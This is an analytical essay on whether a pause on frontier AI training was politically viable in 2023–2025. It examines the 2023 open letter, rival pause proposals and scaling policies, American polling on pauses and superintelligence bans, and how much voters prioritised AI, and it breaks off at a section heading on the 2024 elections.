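# Whether a pause on frontier AI was ever politically viable in 2023 to 2025

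## What was asked for, and what would make it politically viable?

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary stop to the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one. By September more than 30,000 people had signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no company paused in response.

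Polls in the same period found more support than opposition for a pause, and often majority support. Yet the public record shows no head of government, ministry or major party adopting the demand. This gap is hard to explain partly because pollsters, campaigners and politicians used "pause" for several demands that would stop different things for different lengths of time.

### Frontier AI, training compute and scaling frameworks

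Companies and regulators typically use "frontier AI" to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. Only a few companies build such models, mainly because training them is expensive. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

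Compute matters politically because officials can measure it. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, argues that a general-purpose model's compute largely tracks its abilities and the size of its risks. It adds that chips come from a highly centralised supply chain, so governments can monitor them more easily than talent, data or algorithms. The brief also shows a weakness in the letter's threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so a legislator drafting a rule around that threshold would have had to rely on an outside estimate, which put it at about eight times as much as the next closest model. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models over time.

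A scaling framework, or responsible scaling policy, is a company's published policy tying further development to safety tests and safeguards. As described in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the developer states which abilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. The AI company Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and other companies followed with documents under various names (AISafety.info, *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*).

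### The letter of March 2023

The main request in the Future of Life Institute's letter was for "all AI labs" to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. Two days after the press picked up the letter, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed its meaning. The organisers did not want a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market, and they thought the request affected only "a very small pool of actors". They suggested training compute as a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4" and said that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but they did not specify one.

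The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write and adopt shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would ensure any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. Meanwhile, developers were to help policymakers strengthen governance: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The organisers admitted in the FAQ that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would direct political will towards it.

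The signatories wanted governments to act only if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. In that case, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium", meaning a legally binding pause. This was their only demand of governments, and they did not say which governments should act, under what powers, at what threshold, or what would end the moratorium.

The organisers did not supply the missing details afterwards either. Their April brief for policymakers makes seven recommendations, but none is a moratorium, so it offered no draft to a minister who wanted to introduce one in spring 2023. The closest recommendation would make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a completed risk assessment, backed by chips whose firmware could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. That would be a licensing system, perhaps a strict one.

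Some of the people behind the letter did not expect to get what it asked for. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. These remarks are about companies, not what a government might have done. But they suggest that the letter served partly as an alarm, so its signatures are weak evidence that 30,000 people wanted this exact measure.

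*Pause For Thought*, an autumn 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month pause, and calls the letter a compromise that "nobody really supported". The debaters came from a small circle of people already worried about AI, so their views can't be taken to represent all the signatories. They objected that the pause might achieve nothing, since most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If the pause did delay training, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and the companies might then make one large jump instead of several small ones.

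### Five demands under one name

Below, "halt" means any pause, moratorium or ban on developing frontier AI. The six-month pause is the version with a start date, a minimum length and a capability threshold set at GPT-4.

On the day the letter made the news, TIME magazine published a call for an indefinite moratorium, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for two decades that AI more intelligent than humans could kill everyone. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted a worldwide stop to large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. He also proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, tracking of every advanced chip sold, and a readiness to destroy a rogue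 data centre by airstrike. A politician could reject all of these proposals and still support the letter's six-month pause.

Under a conditional pause, a developer or regulator commits in advance to stopping development if a model shows a specified dangerous ability or if safeguards fall short. METR gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer unable to protect such a model from theft would have to avoid building further models with that ability until its security was good enough. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models advance faster than its safety procedures. Such a commitment is much easier to make than an immediate pause because a company can keep it for years without stopping.

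In October 2023 METR amended its page after some readers worried that it seemed to present a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate one. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, compared the options in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a durable, global and effectively enforced pause would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies, but would be politically and practically challenging and have major drawbacks. In the discussion under the post, he guessed that very good scaling policies backed by international regulation would still need much less political will than a global moratorium, though he said this was open to debate.

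A slowdown is any measure that reduces the pace of development without stopping it. Licences, audits and export controls on chips can all have that effect. In September 2023 Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" about a coming British summit, which he saw as the best bet for "slowing down" AI. A voter who tells a pollster that AI should go more slowly is asking for a slowdown, and may or may not want anything stronger.

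The last of the five is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Like Yudkowsky's moratorium, the prohibition has no end date, but it covers a kind of system that nobody had yet built, so a company could train a model far beyond GPT-4 and still comply. Russell, who signed both this statement and the 2023 letter, said the new proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, press release). He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

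Geoffrey Hinton rejected one of these proposals and supported another. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in spring 2023 to warn about the technology. He did not sign the March letter, and in May he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He said that China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. In October 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence (Bloomberg, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). He may have changed his mind, but the two positions are compatible, because a person can want today's AI to keep improving and also want nobody to build a system that surpasses everyone until it is safe. A survey with a single question about "pausing AI" would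 not have captured both positions.

### The order of events

The demands came at different times. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had not signed it, endorsed a 22-word statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the new text dropped "that contentious pause business altogether". By the time the six months ran out, the organisers had shifted their emphasis too. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) called for registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences for deploying powerful systems. Aguirre said that leaders needed the "technical and legal capability to steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous", which is closer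 to a conditional pause than to the March demand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Date printed on the open letter |
| 29 March 2023 | The press reports the letter; TIME publishes Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite moratorium |
| 12 April 2023 | The Future of Life Institute issues its brief for policymakers |
| 30 May 2023 | Company heads sign the statement on extinction risk |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first scaling framework |
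| 22 September 2023 | Six months have passed since the letter's date |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its general account of such policies |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts a summit on frontier AI |
| 22 October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute releases the superintelligence statement |
| 2 December 2025 | The Future of Life Institute reports that AI companies' safety practices fall short of their public commitments |

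No company had published a scaling framework until three days before the end of the six-month pause that the signatories had asked for, so a finished alternative from the companies cannot explain why governments did not impose a moratorium in spring and summer 2023. The idea could still have had some influence earlier, since METR had been consulting several parties on it before it became public.

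### Four tests of political viability

A measure is politically viable if there is a realistic chance that people with the power to enact it would adopt it and could carry it out. This is separate from whether a halt would have been wise, although doubts about its wisdom can lose it votes.

The first test of political viability is whether the measure has a sponsor with power, meaning a minister, a party leader or a sitting legislator who can introduce a bill. Most of the politicians who signed the open letters held no such position. Andrew Yang, who signed in 2023, had run for president in 2020 but held no office. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories of the 2025 statement included seven former members of the US Congress, who could no longer introduce bills.

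Next, a government or legislature has to consider the measure formally, for instance as a bill in committee or a written option before ministers. General activity on AI does not count. In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute listed developments since its letter, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, but all of these happened without any official weighing a pause. A petition from outside does not count either. In the week of the letter a campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, to stop new GPT releases, but the request does not show that the agency considered doing so. This test can miss cases because ministries do not publish every option they discuss, so a missing paper is only moderate evidence that nobody wrote one.

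The third test is whether there are enough votes to pass the measure, or a leader willing to use executive powers. Polls are indirect evidence of this, because legislators have little reason to take on the companies if a majority likes a pause but votes on other issues.

Last, a government would have to enforce the pause by detecting and stopping forbidden training runs, and would need some answer to the worry that rivals abroad would carry on. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but still finds significant barriers "even in the context of serious political will". A halt could therefore win the votes and still fail because the government couldn't enforce it. Doubts about enforcement can also lead officials not to sponsor a measure in the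 first place.

The answers will differ between the five demands. A slowdown might pass all four tests in a year when an indefinite moratorium passed none, so a slowdown's success is not evidence that a moratorium was viable.

### Three possible verdicts

A halt that failed the tests was never viable if no plausible course of events between 2023 and 2025 would have led it to pass. It was only conditionally viable if some event that did not occur, such as a disaster traced to an AI model or an agreement between Washington and Beijing, would have changed enough minds. Anyone who calls a halt conditionally viable should name the event and give some reason to think it would have changed votes, because almost any policy would be viable after some imaginable catastrophe.

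The remaining verdict is that a halt was viable but defeated, meaning that officials could have imposed one but lobbying, an election or a competing policy prevented it. This is the hardest of the three to establish. A defeat normally leaves evidence, such as a bill that lost narrowly, an amendment that its sponsor withdrew under pressure, or a minister who argued for the measure and was overruled. The strong form of the charge against scaling frameworks depends on this verdict, because the companies could not have taken from governments an option that governments never had.

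## How many people supported a pause, and how much did the wording matter?

Five days after the press reported the open letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause. In total, 69% supported it, including 41% who did so strongly, while 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure. Before asking the question, YouGov (2023) told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for such a pause and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but it did not present any opposing views.

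In a sample this large, chance error is less than one percentage point, so the doubts are about the question. It gave only one side's case and was vaguer than the letter. The signatories wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, while YouGov asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" without saying which kinds. YouGov also did not specify whether companies would stop voluntarily or governments would make them. A person who disliked AI-generated pictures and a person who wanted Congress to halt OpenAI's next training run could both have answered yes.

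### What happened when respondents heard both sides

Later that month YouGov asked a new sample, randomly giving each person one of three versions of the question. With no context, 58% supported the pause and 23% opposed it. Among people who read about the signatories, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. Among those who also read a short statement of opposition, 60% supported it and 21% opposed it. Figures from this experiment appear in a poll report by Rethink Priorities, a research group that studies public attitudes, and in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys.

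This is the best evidence on wording because people were randomly assigned to see one of the three versions. The groups should therefore have been alike in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers came from the wording or from chance. Support differed by only three points between the highest and lowest groups, and chance alone can easily produce a four-point gap even in groups of 1,000 people. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the wordings it tried. But it varied only the introduction, so all three groups judged the same vague and temporary proposal.

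Rethink Priorities ran its own poll in April 2023 with a more neutral introduction, to avoid hinting at the answer the researchers might want. Respondents read that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter, whereas YouGov had specified more than 1,000. They also read a short account of what other technology leaders thought. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents online, kept 2,444 who passed attention checks, and adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

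Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every group that Rethink Priorities examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it, and the oldest respondents were the most supportive. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

The researchers found no difference by party in support for a pause. Democrats were, however, more likely than Republicans to want a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, an idea that about 70% of adults supported. The researchers suggested, as one possible explanation, that people asked about a pause may have pictured companies stopping voluntarily. If so, the 51% probably overstates support for a government-imposed moratorium. They also warned that the subject was new to most respondents, so some answers may be "pseudo-opinions" formed on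 the spot.

An online sample leaves out the roughly 7% of American adults who never use the internet. This probably didn't inflate the result, because where Rethink Priorities found differences by internet use, the people who went online least tended to be more concerned about AI.

### Why net support fell from 56 points to 24

In a 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution about AI, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. This was the only pause question in AI Impacts' review that specified legal force, so it comes closest to asking about a moratorium.

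The table sets these results side by side. Net support is the share in favour minus the share against, in percentage points.

| Poll | What respondents judged | For | Against | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Six-month pause, after the signatories' case | 69% | 13% | 56 |
| YouGov experiment, April 2023 | Six-month pause, after the signatories' case | 61% | 19% | 42 |
| YouGov experiment, April 2023 | Six-month pause, after both sides' case | 60% | 21% | 39 |
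| YouGov experiment, April 2023 | Six-month pause, with no context | 58% | 23% | 35 |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on AI research, after both sides' case | 51% | 25% | 26 |
| AIPI and YouGov, 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 24 |

Net support falls by 32 points from the top of the table to the bottom, but the wording of the introduction explains little of that. Support was 14 points lower among people in YouGov's experiment who read only the signatories' case than in its 3 April poll, which used the same framing. Something else must explain that gap, perhaps who answered or the few days between the two surveys. Adding the opponents' view lowered net support by three more points.

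Another 13 points separate YouGov's two-sided version from the Rethink Priorities poll. The two organisations used different samples and described the two sides differently. Rethink Priorities also counted a fifth of adults as neutral, an answer missing from YouGov's 3 April poll, and some of them might have leaned towards a pause if pressed. The last two points of the 32-point difference appear when the question changes to a legally enforced pause, again with a different sample. Only three of the 32 points come from a randomised comparison. None of these pollsters randomly varied whether the pause would be voluntary or compulsory, the distinction whose effect a legislator would most want to know.

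Who sponsored the polls does not explain the pattern either. AI Impacts cautions that AIPI is an advocacy organisation and that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda, but these two reported the lowest support for a pause. The highest support came from a question of 3 April that YouGov published itself, and a sponsor who wanted a high figure could have got one by copying its wording.

YouGov asked about the six-month pause again later in 2023. AI Impacts lists one repeat with 56% for and 20% against, close to the results of the April experiment, so support lasted for at least some months after the letter. It lists another repeat with 58% strongly in favour and 22% somewhat in favour, but the 58% is probably total support entered in the wrong place, because those two figures and the opponents together would leave almost nobody unsure.

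### Slowing down without stopping

Support for a slowdown was usually higher than support for a pause, but it depended on the choices pollsters offered. AIPI launched in August 2023 with a YouGov survey of voters in which, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. AI Impacts also reports the 72%, but says 12% wanted faster development. It attributes the 8% to another AIPI question, in which 82% chose to "go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments.

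Both questions, as AI Impacts records them, offered a choice between slower and faster development. Public First, another polling organisation, also let people choose the current pace. Only 33% wanted to slow down, while 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. The samples differ, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that many people who choose "slower" over "faster" don't strongly object to the current pace. Data for Progress, a polling firm, gave people one message for slowing AI and one against, and 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second.

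Some pollsters mentioned slower progress when they asked about regulation. In its AIMS survey of attitudes to AI, the Sentience Institute, a research group, found about 71% support for regulation that slows AI. *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reported that 57% of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. In the same poll, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them. That would also slow development, but the statement as reported did not mention any delay.

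The argument about China lowered support for restrictions in some polls but did not reverse it. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development in the United States, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. The project noted that the threat of China taking the lead could weaken this support. In the same year, TIME reported an AIPI poll in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of competing with China by racing ahead without domestic regulation.

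AIPI had an obvious interest in that result, but Fox News got a similar one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that most voters opposed a race, but it is weak evidence that they supported a pause, because a company can call almost anything careful.

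By 2026, polls were finding majorities for a slower pace even when they offered a middle option. In a February survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 64% in an Associated Press poll in October (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). It was lower, at half, in a September poll of voters (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026).

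These questions measure only whether people think AI is moving too fast. An Ipsos survey in March 2026 went a step further, and 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the campaign group Public Citizen, cites that figure to argue for regulation. In the same survey, 76% felt that people needed to keep up with AI's advance, so many respondents must have agreed with both statements.

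### A ban against its alternatives

Most of these polls asked people whether they supported or opposed a pause by itself. Legislators choose between measures, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters were asked to do the same. In several questions, they had to pick one of two policies. The three policies compared were mandatory safety and security standards aimed at extreme risks, such as AI that helps create biological weapons or evades human control; a ban on systems more powerful than today's; and no regulation, which would leave responsibility with users.

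In AIPI's polling, voters chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban or no regulation, voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%.

Support for a ban was therefore 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative offered. If the same people answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who preferred a ban to no rules did not choose a ban when standards were an option. The comparison isn't perfect, because a "temporary" ban is milder than a ban with no stated end, and that word may have won over some voters.

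Two AIPI questions about data centres avoid this problem because they worded the ban identically and changed the alternative. When the alternative was a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters supported a ban. When the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban was 19 points lower, at 38%, and 47% preferred the regulated data centre. By comparison, YouGov's different introductions moved support for a pause by three points at most.

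AIPI campaigns for cautious regulation, so strong support for mandatory standards suits it. Its poll also presented those standards attractively, as a way to prevent bioweapons, but listed no such benefits for a ban. Describing the ban as the only sure protection against losing control of AI might have raised its support above 21%. But the standards led by three to one, so better wording for the ban would probably have narrowed the gap without reversing it.

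CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports similar results from a September 2026 poll. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. CBS News does not campaign on AI, so the poll usefully supports AIPI's finding that even worried voters prefer something milder than a ban.

### Did support for a pause last?

Americans still supported a pause when pollsters described one to them in 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* polled 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August. They heard that some experts wanted to pause work on AI able to beat people at most tasks until governments brought in stronger rules. Of those polled, 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Verasight, a survey company, sponsored the poll itself.

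These figures are close to YouGov's 69% and 13% from April 2023, and Verasight, like YouGov, cited only people who wanted a pause. But YouGov asked about a six-month pause, while Verasight's would last until governments acted, which could take years. Verasight's pause would also cover only systems able to outperform humans at most tasks, so respondents could have supported it without expecting to lose anything already in use. Because of these differences, the two polls cannot be used to measure a trend, but they suggest that about two-thirds of Americans support a temporary pause when it is described briefly, with expert backing and no opposing view.

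The most favourable result for a specific bill came in September 2026, just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposal. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

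*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, names Data for Progress as the pollster and mentions no outside client. It describes the question without giving its exact wording, so it is unclear whether voters heard any argument against the bill or learned that two progressive politicians had proposed it. Sanders is well known, and his name might have reduced Republican support for the bill.

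The question also combined two measures, a problem that neutral wording would not have fixed. A voter who wanted to ban superintelligence but had doubts about the pause had to accept or reject both. The 68% therefore measures support for the two together, and doesn't show how many voters would have supported the pause alone.

This result and the CBS poll, published the same month, can both be right if voters distinguish a "pause" from a "stop". Data for Progress described a pause that would end once safety rules were in place, whereas "stop" implies no end point. It also offered respondents no alternative policy. A voter could support the bill as a way to get rules written and still tell CBS that AI development should go on.

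### Superintelligence

Before the Sanders–Casar bill, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, commissioned polling that appeared in the same month as its call to prohibit superintelligence. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of adults must have supported both. Many people evidently did not see the two as rival policies, which fits the way voters moved between a ban and standards in AIPI's forced choices.

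Respondents also had little confidence that their preferences would be followed. Very few believed that superhuman AI would never be developed, and half expected even expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published these results, so its figures need independent support.

Surveys in 2026 also found some support, and the size of the majority again depended on the question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it could be controlled. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one required little more than proof of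 safety, so 82% is probably near the upper limit of support. Still, three organisations that asked in different ways all found a majority against building superintelligence under present conditions.

### Which halts had a majority?

All these respondents were American. *UK Compass*, a survey of British opinion on AI, covered six policy trade-offs and found the public closely divided on only one, whether to share patient data from the National Health Service with technology companies. Those trade-offs are a poor substitute for a question about a pause. The majorities described here therefore show what members of Congress could have known about their voters, but are weak evidence about the pressure on ministers elsewhere, including in London and Brussels.

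In the United States, a majority of adults supported a six-month pause in 2023, with support between 51% and 69% and opposition never above 25%. Hearing the other side's argument made little difference. But this majority supported a loosely described pause that companies might have undertaken voluntarily. A legally enforced pause fell just short of majority support, with 49% in favor and 25% opposed.

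By 2025 and 2026, about two-thirds of respondents supported an open-ended pause when pollsters described it as lasting until regulation was in place. The Sanders–Casar package would have been legally binding. The later poll results cannot show what voters would have accepted in spring 2023, when few had thought about the question.

A majority supported a slowdown in nearly every poll, with Public First's the clearest exception. The same was true of a prohibition on superintelligence, at least from autumn 2025, when pollsters began to ask about it regularly. Support for a conditional pause is harder to establish, because none of these pollsters asked whether a company should stop if its model showed a specified dangerous ability. The 82% support for requiring proof of control before anyone built smarter-than-human AI suggests that a conditional pause would have been popular.

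When voters could choose mandatory standards instead, only 21% chose an indefinite ban on systems more powerful than today's. That ban was the closest option in these polls to Yudkowsky's worldwide moratorium, which went much further. The result also makes the majorities for a temporary pause weaker evidence that voters wanted a pause in particular. If most supporters of a pause would have settled for binding safety rules, a politician could have offered them those rules without mentioning a pause.

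## Did voters care enough about AI to make politicians act?

Legislators have reason to follow a majority in a poll when ignoring it could cost them votes. For that to happen, voters who support a pause have to keep that view when politicians and companies argue against it, rank it above most other issues, know which candidates agree, and be ready to vote on that basis. Each condition excludes some supporters, so a large majority in a poll can translate into very few votes. Political scientists use "salience" for the weight voters give an issue when they judge politicians.

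### How a measure with 91% support failed

The best-known American example concerns guns. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, then proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. In a Quinnipiac University poll in early April 2013, 91% of voters supported background checks for all gun buyers. On 17 April the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour of the proposal, six votes short of the 60 it needed.

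Support looked much softer after the vote. When Gallup asked whether the Senate should have passed the measure, 65% said yes and 29% said no. In a poll by the Pew Research Center and The Washington Post, 47% were angry or disappointed about the result, while 39% were relieved or very happy. In Gallup's April survey, four months after Sandy Hook, only 4% of Americans had named guns as the country's most important problem. The National Rifle Association, which opposed the measure, grades legislators on their votes and tells its members the grades.

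The Senate's rules also helped block the proposal, since most senators voted for it. But a bill to pause AI would probably have needed 60 votes too, and would have started with far less than 91% support.

### When policy follows opinion

Political scientists disagree about how much influence the public has, but they largely agree that salience increases it. Paul Burstein's review *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases in which researchers had measured the effect, and that the effect was stronger on salient issues. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often when the issue was salient.

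Organised interests may matter more than the average voter. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes. Once they accounted for what affluent Americans and interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect of their own. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

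Critics think this understates the public's influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the policies. Where they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often than the middle class. This weakens the claim that the rich usually get their way against everyone else, but it doesn't change the 43% figure, which shows how often popular proposals fail. A pause had less support than those proposals, and most of its direct costs would have fallen on a few companies with a strong incentive to lobby against it.

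### Did people have settled views about AI?

People often answer survey questions on subjects they have never thought about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati-area residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion. Similarly, Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people interviewed several times over four years switched sides on an issue almost at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

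Some answers about AI were just as unstable. In one 2023 survey in AI Impacts' review, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while in another, which framed the question differently, the median was 15%. Support for a pause was steadier, and barely changed when YouGov varied the introduction to its question. But reading one sentence of opposing argument in a questionnaire is a much weaker test of that support than months of advertising and speeches from party leaders.

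A daily survey suggests that most people's feelings about AI were mild. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports answers from 8,551 American adults, 11 a day from April 2024, on whether they supported "further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days to the end of May 2026. The average respondent therefore slightly favoured further development during the same period that majorities in other polls supported a pause. These views are compatible, because a person can want development to resume after a pause. But views this mild are unlikely to make many people vote against politicians who don't support a pause.

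An average can hide strong feelings on both sides, and Jones recruited from an online panel with few older people. His results also suggest that some voters took their view of AI from their party. From December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did. Jones hypothesizes that people are more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in government. Such voters would be more likely to change their view of AI than to switch parties over it.

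### How many people named AI as a top problem?

Each month Gallup asks about 1,000 Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. It has no separate category for AI, but has one for the advancement of computers and technology. In every survey from March to September 2023, the six months after the open letter, less than 0.5% of respondents, or fewer than about five people, gave an answer in that category (Gallup, 2023). No one did in October or November, although the November survey began on the day Britain opened its summit on frontier AI (Gallup, 2023). The category reached 1% in March and April 2024, then fell back (Gallup, 2024).

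Gallup's *Mood of the Nation* (2025) covers the presidential campaign. The table gives the percentage of Americans who named each problem.

| Problem | Jul 2024 | Aug 2024 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and poor leadership | 26 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Immigration | 19 | 19 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Economy in general | 13 | 18 | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Guns | 1 | 1 | 5 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
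| Computers and technology | under 0.5 | none | none | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |

The share was still below 0.5% in March 2025 (Gallup's *Environment* (2025)). In the two years after the letter, technology reached 1% in only two of 25 monthly surveys. Respondents could name more than one problem, so they could have named AI alongside inflation or immigration.

Gallup might have missed some concern about AI, because a person who feared losing a job to it could have answered "unemployment". But only 1% to 3% of respondents named unemployment or jobs in the second half of 2024, so Gallup could have missed few people this way. AI Impacts found that even when pollsters listed AI beside other specific threats, people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

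There is less evidence on Britain. In its regular tracker, YouGov asks Britons to pick the most important issues from a fixed list that includes health, the economy and immigration but not AI, so the results can't show how many people would have chosen AI if it had been listed. The omission suggests that YouGov did not regard AI as one of the main issues in British politics.

### The elections of 2024

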